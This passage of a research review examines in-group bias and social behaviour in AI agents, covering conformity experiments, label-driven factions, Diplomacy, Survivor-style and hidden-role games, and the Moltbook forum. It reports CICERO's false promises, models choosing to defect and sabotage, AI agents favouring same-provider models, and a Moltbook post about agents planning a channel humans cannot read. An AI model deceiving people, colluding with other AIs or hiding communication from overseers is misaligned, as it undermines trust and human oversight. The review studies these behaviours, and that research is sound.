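| Humans | 11.8% |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% |

An AI majority raised the error rate 4.1 points above the 13.3 per cent baseline, or about one extra wrong answer in 24 questions. The small drop with a human majority was not significant.

People respond more strongly than the models to whether a majority belongs to their own group. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues in which participants agreed with an obviously wrong answer 32 per cent of the time when there were no groups, 58 per cent when it came from their own group and 8 per cent when it came from another group. A majority from their own group raised people's conformity by about 80 per cent, while an AI majority raised the models' conformity by about 30 per cent. A majority from another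 group cut people's conformity by three quarters. A majority from the other colour group cut the models' conformity by nearly as much, about two thirds, but a human majority barely cut it at all.

Models discounted Green's answers far more than humans' answers, which seems to support the idea that they give humans special protection. Soffer and colleagues mention that possibility and a simpler one, that models may assume unlabelled participants in a study are human. In that case, the human label added no information.

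Loyalty may not explain the higher agreement with AIs either, since a model might reasonably expect AI assistants to be good at science questions. When Soffer and colleagues labelled the wrong majority "safety-aligned" without saying whether the model was too, agreement rose to 19.6 per cent, so a flattering label can increase agreement without any shared group. But expected ability can't explain the colour results, and it doesn't easily explain what happened when one of the seven, labelled human, gave the correct answer. The models then sided with the AI majority more often than when there was no dissenter, although a correct dissent is a reason to trust the majority less.

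When the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the baseline fell to 6.7 per cent and neither the AI label nor the human label made a significant difference. The effect therefore matters mainly where developers skip reasoning to save money. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether much larger models would behave the same way.

### What the models had read about people

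Kumar and colleagues changed what models had read about AI users before the trust game, and compared several kinds of partner whose records were identical. The table shows how much of $10 the model copies sent after seeing ten of the partner's past exchanges.

| Partner | Partner's record | Copies that read about helpful users | Copies that read about exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
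| AI-assistant user | Generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

When the partner had a generous record, the distrust was much stronger towards AI-assistant users than towards people in general. When the partner had no record, the two kinds of copy differed less if the partner was an AI agent than if it was a person.

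Recognising a partner as human was not enough to make a model fair. The copies trained on text about exploiters sent an AI-assistant user with a generous record less than half of what they sent a random device, although such a user is plainly a person. Either the training weakened a norm of fairness towards humans, or the model never had a norm covering all humans, only associations with particular kinds of people. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot return anything, the copies trained on text about helpful users still gave AI-assistant users more on average, but the results for the other copies varied considerably between training runs.

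### Is a norm holding back a bias?

Wang and colleagues explain their results by proposing that agents have absorbed an in-group bias from human writing, and that a separate norm of fairness to humans suppresses this bias whenever the agents recognise a human. The suppression is only interesting if the bias exists, and the evidence for a persistent bias is weaker than it looks.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models with arbitrary groups. In the version closest to Tajfel's, agents split ten points between a member of each group and kept none. The label alone added 2.7 points of favouritism in GPT-4o-mini, the model that Wang and colleagues used, and over 9 in two newer ones. But it added nothing in GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. (Letting agents keep points for themselves shrank the effect in every model where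 it had been large.)

Chen also gave agents invented histories of earlier rounds. When everyone in the history had split evenly, favouritism nearly vanished. When the agent's own group had favoured the other group, all 18 models also favoured the other group, by 0.8 to 9 points. A built-in bias shouldn't reverse that easily. Chen concludes that agents copy the group behaviour they have seen. They may also copy their own, since GPT-4o-mini favoured its group by 4.5 points after seeing only a record of its own past favouritism. The agents in the study by Wang and colleagues kept notes on their earlier choices, which may be why they became more biased as the trials went on.

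Opus 5.5 comes closest to having a restraint. It copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own (0.8 points). But no partner in that experiment was described as human, so this looks like a general reluctance to show favouritism.

Imitation could explain both halves of Wang and colleagues' result. Tajfel's first experiment, published in *Scientific American* in 1970, used 64 schoolboys. Wang and colleagues had 64 agents play pupils at one school and choose among columns of numbers. A model that has read about Tajfel's experiment could simply reproduce its result. When the other group is human, the setup no longer matches the original, and the model may draw on the many texts that say an AI should treat people fairly. Chen cites a warning by Barrie and Törnberg that researchers cannot distinguish behaviour that emerges among agents from behaviour reproduced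 from their training data.

A model that only repeated Tajfel's textbook result would have favoured its own group whatever history Chen showed it, so imitation can't fully explain Chen's results. It may still explain the bias of agents without such a history. The newest models show no bias, but that doesn't settle the question either, because they may recognise the test and avoid the well-known mistake.

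Small changes in wording also affect the results more than they should if the bias is a settled attitude. When Chen deleted the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from over half to a quarter. Wang and colleagues used a very similar sentence in their prompt. They also told the agent that its own outcome depends on how others allocate points to it, which gives it a reason to support its group in the hope that the group will support it.

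Or the agents may have been doing what the prompt seemed to call for. Group membership was the only thing they knew about the recipients that could matter, and developers train models to use what a prompt contains. A prompt stressing that the other group is human suggests just as clearly that the agent should be nice to that group. Soffer and colleagues' prompt refers to "AI assistants like you", which could easily be read as encouragement to take sides.

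### A result that would separate the explanations

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, every human belonged to the other group, so identity and group membership changed together. Researchers could separate them by putting some humans in the agent's own group. Suppose that agents favour their own group by 6 points among AIs and by nothing when the outsider is human, which is close to what happened in the example matrix. Three simple accounts fit both results but disagree about the two pairings nobody has tried:

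| Own-group recipient | Other-group recipient | Agents avoid putting humans at a disadvantage | Agents give any human 6 points' advantage | The word "human" makes agents fair to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| AI | Human | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human | AI | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Human | Human | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Only the pattern 6, 0, 6, 0 would support the interpretation that Wang and colleagues prefer, and it would also have to persist when the scenario changed. For example, agents could divide delivery slots between couriers instead of points between pupils. If they were imitating Tajfel's experiments, their bias should fade as the task looked less like his, whereas if they were merely sensitive to wording, it should vary without any such trend. To test for compliance, researchers could tell some copies that the experimenters expect agents to favour their own group and tell others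 that they expect the opposite. If the choices followed the hint, they would be weak evidence of how agents treat humans or AIs.

The agents would also need to estimate the probability that each partner is a real person. A model told in a prompt that its partner is "human" may doubt it, and in all three studies that doubt would have been correct. If real people were playing, the agent could judge them by their messages and choices as well as the label. An agent that splits points evenly with "a human" might still avoid an actual person who writes carelessly and breaks promises.

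## Mixed-model groups with true, false and missing labels

AI agents built on different models have true identities, so researchers can give them false labels and test whether they side with agents built on the same model or go by the labels. This isn't possible with an imaginary partner that a prompt calls human, because the partner has no true identity for the label to contradict. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave false labels to agents in groups of 9, 12 or 25.

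Each group mixed three to five families of open-weight models, drawn from Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. In every round, each agent voted and sent its vote and a short message to two other agents of its choice. Agents saw only the messages addressed to them.

In Leader Election, a candidate needed three quarters of the votes, and the group had 20 rounds to agree. In Exclusion, the agents voted to remove one another, and each removal required about two thirds of the votes. The group won if it shrank to the size of its smallest family in time. Neither game had a correct answer, and no agent earned anything by supporting its own family.

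The researchers changed only what the agents were told about identity. Some groups had no labels. In others, each agent saw its own true family name and everyone else's. In a third set, the names were shuffled so that every agent received a false one. The researchers also replaced the names with colours such as teal and coral, either giving each family its own colour or mixing families within each colour.

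### Scoring a split

To find factions, Del Giudice and colleagues measured how often an agent's vote matched the one that another agent had just sent it:

agreement from i to j = (times j's next vote matched the vote i had sent) / (times i wrote to j)

Suppose six agents play with shuffled names:

| Agent | True family | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemma | GPT-OSS |
| 2 | Gemma | Qwen |
| 3 | GPT-OSS | Gemma |
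| 4 | GPT-OSS | Qwen |
| 5 | Qwen | Gemma |
| 6 | Qwen | GPT-OSS |

Each agent writes to every other agent four times. The recipient's next vote matches the sender's three times out of four if they have the same label, and once out of four otherwise. The agreement rate is therefore 0.75 within labels and 0.25 between them, a ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the label made no difference.

The researchers then added up the matches in both directions and ran the Louvain algorithm, which groups agents that agree more than their overall level of agreement would predict. Agents that share a label, such as 1 and 6, match 6 times, while agents with different labels match twice. Each agent therefore has 6 + 4 × 2 = 14 matches, and the six totals add up to 84. By chance, any two agents would have about 14 × 14 / 84 = 2.3 matches. Only pairs that share a label exceed that, so the algorithm finds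 three communities: 1 and 6, 2 and 4, and 3 and 5.

Adjusted mutual information scores how well these communities fit the labels. A perfect fit scores 1, and random groupings average 0. There are 15 ways to divide six agents into three pairs. One reproduces all three label pairs and scores 1, six reproduce one pair and score 1/6, and eight reproduce none and score −1/4:

(1 × 1 + 6 × 1/6 − 8 × 1/4) / 15 = 0

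The communities in the example score 1 when compared with the labels and −0.25 when compared with the true families. Del Giudice and colleagues counted a group as factional only if both the agreement ratio and the community score were reliably above chance over 50 runs.

### What the groups followed

The groups split by label in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names, but did not split by family in any of the 12 without labels. The table gives the scores for groups of nine with three agents from each family.

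| Labels | Communities compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True names | True families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled names | Labels | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled names | True families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| One colour per family | Colours | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled colours | True families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

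Larger groups with true names split less cleanly. With five agents from each of five families, the scores were 0.28 in Leader Election and 0.61 in Exclusion.

Qwen models mostly did not group together under false names, which they would have done if they recognised one another's writing and preferred their own kind. With shuffled names, the communities matched the true families reliably in only two of 12 experiments, both with families of four, three and two agents. When everyone in such a group gets a false name and the number of each label stays the same, all the members of one family must share a label, so the labels and the families overlap.

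The messages contained a faint clue to the true families. Each model predicted text from its own family slightly better than text from others, by up to about 7 per cent per character. The factions did not follow this pattern, so loyalty to the true model family can't be the main cause of the split.

The agents may still have been loyal to the family they believed was theirs. When Del Giudice and colleagues asked the models which family they belonged to, the models answered correctly 35 per cent of the time without a label. With a false label, they repeated the false name 78 per cent of the time and gave the true one 11 per cent of the time. A Qwen model that sided with "Gemma" agents may therefore have believed it was siding with its own kind. As with any hidden identity, the low scores without labels are not evidence that the agents were impartial.

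The split doesn't depend on what agents think of particular models, though one agent did explain its vote by writing that "Qwen models are usually reliable". Groups also split along colours, which have no such reputation, and in Exclusion they did so even more cleanly than along family names. The names may still strengthen the split in Leader Election, where the colour scores were somewhat lower.

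### The cost of the split

True labels made groups slower and less successful. Each cell of the table shows the figure without labels first, then the figure with true labels.

| Game | Agents | Rounds | Tokens generated | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 6.9, 9.8 | 91,000, 161,000 | 100%, 96% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 7.2, 10.5 | 114,000, 208,000 | 99%, 86% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 7.9, 10.9 | 216,000, 403,000 | 99%, 84% |
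| Exclusion | 9 | 12.0, 13.9 | 166,000, 227,000 | 100%, 89% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 17.3, 18.8 | 219,000, 295,000 | 82.5%, 50% |

Del Giudice and colleagues summarise the effect of labels as 30 per cent more rounds, 55 per cent more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and a fall in success from 96 to 81 per cent. The success figures average the five rows above and depend heavily on the last one. Without it, success falls from 99.5 to about 89 per cent. The averages also leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was nearly impossible even without labels. Only 8 of 100 groups succeeded then, and none did with labels.

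Factions can cause deadlock. In an election with four families of three, a candidate needs nine votes, but a family that backs its own member can give them only three.

The researchers also had groups elect a leader to answer questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Groups of nine answered 75 per cent correctly with true labels and 82 per cent without labels. In one run, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one. The first agent then switched to the wrong answer after two Qwen agents sent it. The group elected the agent that the first agent had voted for and got the question wrong.

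Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from agents, so that only the software managing the group can see them. In debates, AI agents may adopt a peer's view uncritically or stick to their own earlier answer. To address this, *When Identity Skews Debate*, by Choi, Zhu and Li, similarly proposes anonymising the responses so that agents can't tell which were their own.

### Labels as coordination devices

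An agent in Leader Election has to guess whom the others will support, and a shared label narrows the choice. Game theorists call an option that stands out in this way a focal point. For example, when two people can win a prize by naming the same number between 1 and 100 without talking, many choose 1, 50 or 100.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on problems like this and found that they often coordinated at least as well as people. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, also played in the groups that Del Giudice and colleagues studied. The models relied heavily on surface cues such as the order of the options. An agent labelled Qwen might therefore vote for a Qwen candidate only because it expects other agents labelled Qwen to do the same. The split would then be a way to coordinate and would not be evidence of whom the agent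 wants to help.

Some agents did reason this way. At the start of one Exclusion game, a GPT-OSS model with a Nemotron label noted that it didn't know the others' strategies, so it could "try to coordinate removal with other Nemotron agents". The agreement score can't distinguish this reasoning from loyalty. It also can't distinguish influence from coincidence, because two agents who independently vote for the first Qwen agent on the list count as agreeing.

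But the labels were a poor way for the whole group to coordinate. Without them, 99 to 100 per cent of groups elected a leader. Agents who saw labels could still use whatever had helped those groups agree, such as the agents' numbers. An agent that cared only about electing someone should have dropped its faction's candidate once the vote deadlocked.

The groups with unequal families also help test whether agents were using labels to help the whole group agree. If they were, labels should have done less harm in these groups than in balanced ones, because when nine of 25 agents share one label, that label is an obvious place to converge. Del Giudice and colleagues found no significant difference. This is evidence against efficient coordination, but not against clumsy coordination, where agents first agree with those who share their label and then get stuck. Small models could easily make that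 mistake, and Aharon and colleagues found that more reasoning did not make models better at tacit coordination.

The agents may also have voted to benefit their faction. In one election, a Qwen model labelled GPT wrote that supporting a Qwen candidate "weakens our collective influence" and changed its vote. The prompt may have encouraged this by making the position sound valuable, since the leader would be the group's "sole direct channel of communication with humans".

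The Exclusion prompt gives agents a more selfish reason to form factions. It states that each agent wins if few enough agents remain, but doesn't specify whether removed agents win too. An agent that thinks it has to survive to win needs allies, and in a balanced group the permitted number of survivors equals the size of one family. An agent could reasonably infer from this prompt that it has a personal stake, although Del Giudice and colleagues describe both games as having no stakes for individual agents. That may partly explain why the splits were sharper in Exclusion.

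An agent may instead treat its label as a role to play. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) reports that four small models followed their payoffs less when their prompts gave them personas. Similarly, an agent whose prompt first calls it "a Qwen agent" may act as it thinks a Qwen representative should, even when this hurts the group.

Researchers could separate coordination from favouritism by letting agents divide points privately after the election, when there is nothing left to agree on. If the label had only helped agents coordinate, they should treat strangers the same whether or not they share that label. Chen ran a similar test after ten rounds of a points-sharing game. On 13 of 15 OpenAI models, those rounds made agents favour strangers who shared their label, even though the agents could have kept the points. When Chen moved agents to another group, 14 of the 15 models favoured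 strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one.

Coordination can't explain those choices, because each agent divided the points alone. The choices make it more plausible that the factions in Leader Election also involved some favouritism, though Chen's agents may only have been copying what they had seen their groups do. The favouritism, whatever it consists of, shifts easily from one label to another, as it did when Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the names.

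Del Giudice and colleagues tested only fairly small open-weight models, and larger ones may be less likely to start factions. In Chen's live games, GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But after reading an invented history in which each group favoured itself, it gave its own group 5.6 more of the 10 points than the other group, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave its own group 5.7 more. A large model might therefore join a faction that smaller models had started.

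The groups also contained no people, so the results can't show whether agents would unite against human members. If AI agents in a mixed society voted together, researchers could not tell from the vote alone whether the agents were hostile to people or had used "AI" as a convenient label to agree on.

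## Games of alliance, betrayal and hidden roles

Researchers have used games of alliance and betrayal to study how honest AI agents are and whether they side with other AIs. In some of these games, players may lie and break promises, and nobody can win without voting to remove another player. A betrayal or a hostile-looking vote may therefore only mean that the player has understood the rules.

### CICERO among people who did not know

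In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. Players can rarely advance without someone else's support, and no agreement is binding.

Meta entered its AI agent CICERO in an online Diplomacy league in 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that CICERO played 40 games against 82 people and averaged 25.8 per cent of the points in a game, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. The website told users that some game modes included AI agents, but nobody told the players that their games did. No player's messages during the games showed a suspicion that CICERO was an AI, though one player voiced that suspicion afterwards.

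The researchers explain in the paper's supplement that they expected people to treat a known AI differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, several players had tried to find the AI so they could attack it. This isn't clear evidence of dislike, since a player might attack an AI because it is likely to be a strong opponent.

CICERO combined a planner with a language model that was small for its time. The planner predicted what the other players would do and chose CICERO's orders. The language model then wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters discarded any that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would have weakened CICERO's position. The planner revised the orders after every message, and CICERO played the latest ones at the end of the turn.

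### The dispute over its honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful". It based its messages about the current turn on the orders it planned to give, so in principle they were honest when sent, but it could change its plan soon afterwards. Its plans for future turns came from a model that imitated human players, who often break their word. Its message filters also tended to remove messages that would have warned a player of a coming attack. In a test, they caught only 65 per cent of the messages that contradicted the plan.

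In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues searched the game transcripts and concluded that CICERO was "an expert liar". In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend the same sea, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't have just changed its mind, because it made the promise after planning the betrayal. In another game, CICERO attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

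CICERO's girlfriend excuse probably came from imitating human chat, since it had nothing to do with any plan on the board. The North Sea promise is harder to explain as innocent, although in a transcript a message that the filters missed would look the same as a deliberate lie. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition avoids the question of intent because it doesn't require the machine to have beliefs or goals. Their selected examples show that CICERO made false promises, but they can't settle whether it was "largely honest", because that depends on how often it did so.

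For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games with two to four people each and CICERO in the remaining seats. They told the human players beforehand that they would face a bot. CICERO won 20 of the games. Players marked their own lies and the messages they suspected were lies, and software checked whether promised moves matched the final orders.

| Share of messages | CICERO to people | People to people | People to CICERO |
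|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient suspected a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% | not asked |
| Software found a broken promise | 0.76% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Sender admitted a lie | not asked | 2.0% | 5.3% |

(The last row is a recalculation. Wongkamjan and colleagues give 0.6 and 3.7 per cent because they divide both counts by all the messages people sent, most of which went to CICERO.)

People suspected CICERO twice as often as they suspected one another, although software for detecting broken promises found fewer in its messages than in theirs. The suspicion could be prejudice, because by the end of a game players were fairly good at telling which opponents were CICERO. But about half of the broken promises the software reported were errors, and it couldn't detect false offers of alliance. CICERO also sent about twice as many messages per player as people did. If the extra messages contained no promises, it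 broke its promises about as often as people did. Calling CICERO "largely honest" is therefore defensible by the low standard of human Diplomacy players.

People also lied to CICERO more than twice as often as to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest this was because players thought it would not hold a grudge. If so, the extra lies were a sensible strategy and are poor evidence of hostility towards machines.

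### Votes for the same provider

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game modelled on the television show *Survivor* in which all the players are AI agents. Each of the 999 games had seven different models from a pool of 49, playing under invented names such as PXBB. In each of five rounds, every player chose another for a private conversation, gave a speech to the group and voted secretly to remove someone. The last two players then gave final speeches, and the five eliminated players picked the winner.

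The voters did not know which model or company was behind each name. They had only the speeches, their private conversations, the announcements of who had left and their notes. Even so, they were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist made by the same company as they were (95 per cent confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8).

To estimate this, Murphy used only finals between models from different providers, which gave 3,601 pairs of a voter and a finalist. Counting how often voters chose their own provider would have been misleading. OpenAI's finalists were popular with everyone, so OpenAI voters would often have chosen them without any special preference. The regression therefore gives each provider its own baseline:

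chance of a vote = baseline for the finalist's provider + 8.3 points if the voter has the same provider

An OpenAI finalist had an estimated 61.1 per cent chance of getting a vote from another company's model and a 69.4 per cent chance of getting one from an OpenAI model.

The baselines do not adjust for differences between models from the same provider. OpenAI's baseline covers both GPT-5.5, the strongest player in the pool, and o4-mini, one of the weakest. When several OpenAI models start a game and one reaches the final, the finalist is likely to be the best of them, and the others become voters. Some of the 8.3 points may therefore reflect the finalist's skill. Comparing how different voters judged the same two finalists would remove this problem.

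Murphy estimated the effect at 15.7 points for OpenAI, 10.4 for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic. Only OpenAI's was clearly above zero, though Google's estimate is so imprecise that its true effect could be as large as OpenAI's. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to attribute to chance, and it is evidence that models do not all favor their own kind equally.

Loyalty would require voters to work out which finalist came from their provider and to want that finalist to win for that reason. Agents did not form factions by model family when Del Giudice and colleagues gave them no labels, but the speeches in Agent Island are much longer and contain more clues. Voters might also like writing that resembles their own without considering who wrote it, or models with similar training might find the same arguments convincing.

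Similar models may also play in similar ways and become allies early on. In a game that Murphy prints in part, players XTFR and PXBB had agreed not to vote for each other, and both condemned "disclosure-policing" in nearly the same words. Another player, QSZX, called this evidence of secret coordination, and three of the five remaining players promptly voted QSZX out. XTFR and PXBB went on to reach the final. (Murphy leaves out which models they were, so the example can't show whether they had the same provider.)

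Researchers could test these explanations in stages. Murphy has published the game logs, so they could start by showing the final speeches to copies of the voters that had not played. If the preference disappeared, it probably came from alliances or grudges formed during the game. If it remained, another model could rewrite both speeches in the same style while keeping the arguments. A preference that persisted after the rewriting would suggest a shared taste in arguments. If it disappeared, that would suggest style was the cause, and researchers could then add false provider names to see whether voters followed the name or the writing. Of these results, only a preference that followed the name would suggest loyalty, and even then the voters might just think that provider's models play better.

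### Hidden roles and hidden identities

In Mafia and similar games, players hide a role instead of an identity. A few players are secretly assigned to the mafia and try to eliminate the others, who try to find them through discussion and votes. The same player can be in the mafia in one game and innocent in the next.

Players in games such as Mafia can look for the mafia by asking who benefits from a lie or an odd vote, because a hidden role comes with a goal. Being an AI doesn't come with a goal, so players would look for an AI mainly in how someone writes. Skill at one task may therefore be a poor predictor of skill at the other. Innocent players are supposed to vote out suspected mafia members, but they might vote out a suspected AI because of in-group bias. Researchers could test for this by hiding who is an AI as well as who is in the mafia, assigning roles at random among people and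 AI agents, and checking whether players eliminate innocent AI agents more often than innocent people.

A player given a deceptive role has to lie to play well, so its lies show how well it can deceive, not how inclined it is to do so. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) tested models in Secret Hitler, a game in which a secret fascist minority tries to take over a parliament. The models played the fascist role poorly. They often gave themselves away, and their games were about 40 per cent shorter than human ones. The models included Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. Poor performance doesn't prove a lack of skill, since a model that is reluctant to deceive could fail in the same way.

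Models break promises for different reasons, so a count of broken promises is also an ambiguous measure of betrayal. In the *Survivor*-style games of *SocialGym* (2026), models that called on the others to vote someone out cast the same vote themselves 83 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, weak models voted for players nobody had named, which looks like confusion, while strong models joined another player's call when their own was losing support.

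### Letting players choose to deceive

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) tests how inclined models are to defect by letting them choose their roles. Five models play three missions, and before each one, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Players take turns playing cards that help or harm the mission, and the cards are shuffled before the group sees them. The players then discuss what happened, and the cooperators can accuse one player. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotaging the mission without getting caught. Even five cooperators would draw enough harmful cards to ruin a mission about 9 per cent of the time, so a defector can blame bad luck.

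Olson and colleagues used the same rules in ten settings, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company. They ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often six of the models chose to cooperate.

| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Policing | Insurance | Average of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
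| GPT-4o | 71% | 90% | 86% | 99% | 88% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 39% | 89% | 97% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 83% | 87% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemma3-27B | 85% | 15% | 12% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 22% | 23% | 20% |

Claude rarely chose to defect but was the most successful defector when it did. Gemini defected most of the time and was less successful at it, though it was the best at identifying other defectors. A test that assigned the roles would have made Claude look like the more worrying model, because it would not have shown how often each model chose to defect.

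Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models were willing to act unethically. This conclusion is weakly supported for Claude, because about nine in ten of its defections came from two settings. One was the fantasy quest, where lying harms nobody. The other was a criminal job, where the moral roles appear to be reversed, with cooperators carrying out the crime and defectors helping the police.

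An average score for inclination to deceive would also hide where each model defects. O4-mini and Qwen2.5 both cooperated 78 per cent of the time, but one defected mostly in finance and fantasy and the other mostly in fantasy. The differences between settings suggest that some models act as if ordinary morality doesn't apply in a game. Olson and colleagues wrote the realistic settings to avoid this, but every setting still had cards, points and a winner.

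A model may also choose to defect just to score points. When the researchers multiplied every reward by ten, most models changed their choices little. That doesn't show indifference to points, because the same role is still more profitable. Some models did respond when the researchers raised only the reward for catching a defector, which suggests that payoffs affected their choices. Safety training seems to matter as well. Versions of Gemma and DeepSeek modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests chose to defect considerably more often, while the Qwen and Llama versions changed less.

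### Winning without deceiving

LieCraft counts a defector as skilful if it sabotages missions and outscores the cooperators, but a defector might do both without misleading anyone. AmongUs-X, described in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), measures deception more directly. It uses the video game Among Us, in which crewmates do tasks on a spaceship while hidden impostors kill them. The players meet to discuss the killings and vote on whom to eject. At fixed points in these meetings, the researcher asked the agents what they believed about one another, so it is possible to check whether an impostor's talk misled the others.

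Across 21 models and more than 8,700 games, ratings based on wins correlated strongly with how well models detected impostors when playing as crewmates (r = 0.81). For impostors, the ratings correlated only weakly with success at deception (r = 0.22) and somewhat more with survival (r = 0.47). An impostor can win by killing unseen, so a high win rate doesn't mean it lies well.

The data are too weak to support Mirakhor's conclusion that win rates don't measure deception at all. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 between deception scores and win rates is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.60. The models' deception scores were also all close to zero. If every model is about equally bad at deceiving, differences in deception can't explain differences in wins, even if a much better liar would win more.

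The AmongUs-X results still cast doubt on LieCraft's finding that models better at catching liars are also better at deceiving, because larger open-source models in AmongUs-X were better at detection but not at deception. The disagreement may arise partly because LieCraft measures deception by successful sabotage, the kind of outcome that AmongUs-X found to be a poor guide. Asking LieCraft's cooperators whom they suspected before and after a defector spoke would help to settle this. The question would reveal little to the players, who already know that someone may be lying.

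## Moltbook, an AI network with hidden people

On Moltbook, an online forum that opened on 28 January 2026, people hid among AI agents, whereas in most of the experiments so far AI agents hid among people. The rules allowed only AI agents to post, comment and vote, while people could watch. Every account was therefore labeled as an AI, even when a person did the writing.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook as a kind of Reddit for AI agents. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. Within days of the launch, accounts had founded a religion called Crustafarianism and were posting about "overthrowing" humans, Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. Others seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk saw the site as the "very early stages of the singularity", the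 point at which AI surpasses human intelligence.

But people could easily have written these posts. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, anyone could post as an "agent" by sending the site a short web request, because the site didn't check that an AI had written the text. The site had also left its database open, so an outsider could copy any agent's credentials and post under its name. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, and Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had used his own agent to register a million accounts.

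One of the most alarming posts suggested that agents were planning an encrypted channel that humans couldn't read. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, the post came from a person who had used the database flaw to post as an agent.

### Regular and irregular gaps

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish agents that ran by themselves from agents that people were prompting. OpenClaw wakes each agent on a schedule called its heartbeat. The agent reads the forum, decides whether to post, and goes dormant until the next heartbeat. Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any time.

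Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Suppose two accounts each post five times in 20 hours. The first leaves gaps of 4, 6, 4 and 6 hours. The average gap is 5 hours and every gap is 1 hour away from it, so the standard deviation is 1 and

CoV = 1 / 5 = 0.2

The second leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 18 hours. The average is again 5 hours, but

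standard deviation = √[(4.5² + 4.5² + 4² + 13²) / 4] = 7.5

CoV = 7.5 / 5 = 1.5

Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous, scores above 1 as human-influenced and those in between as unclear. By these thresholds, the first account is acting autonomously and a person is prompting the second.

The data cover the forum's first two weeks, with 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. Li left comments out of the calculation, since an agent can reply as soon as someone mentions it, and classified only accounts with at least five posts. Of these 9,838 accounts, 15.3 per cent scored as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as unclear. Most agents posted too rarely to classify, so the accounts classified as human-influenced make up less than a tenth of all agents.

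### Where six viral episodes began

For each of six topics that had attracted attention, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest match and looked up its author's CoV. He also compared how common the topic was before and after an outage that began when the security flaw came to light.

| Topic | First author's timing | Fall in the topic's share after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
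| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" and stresses that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the six first authors had a CoV at all. If 15.3 per cent of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time:

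(1 − 0.153)⁴ = 0.51

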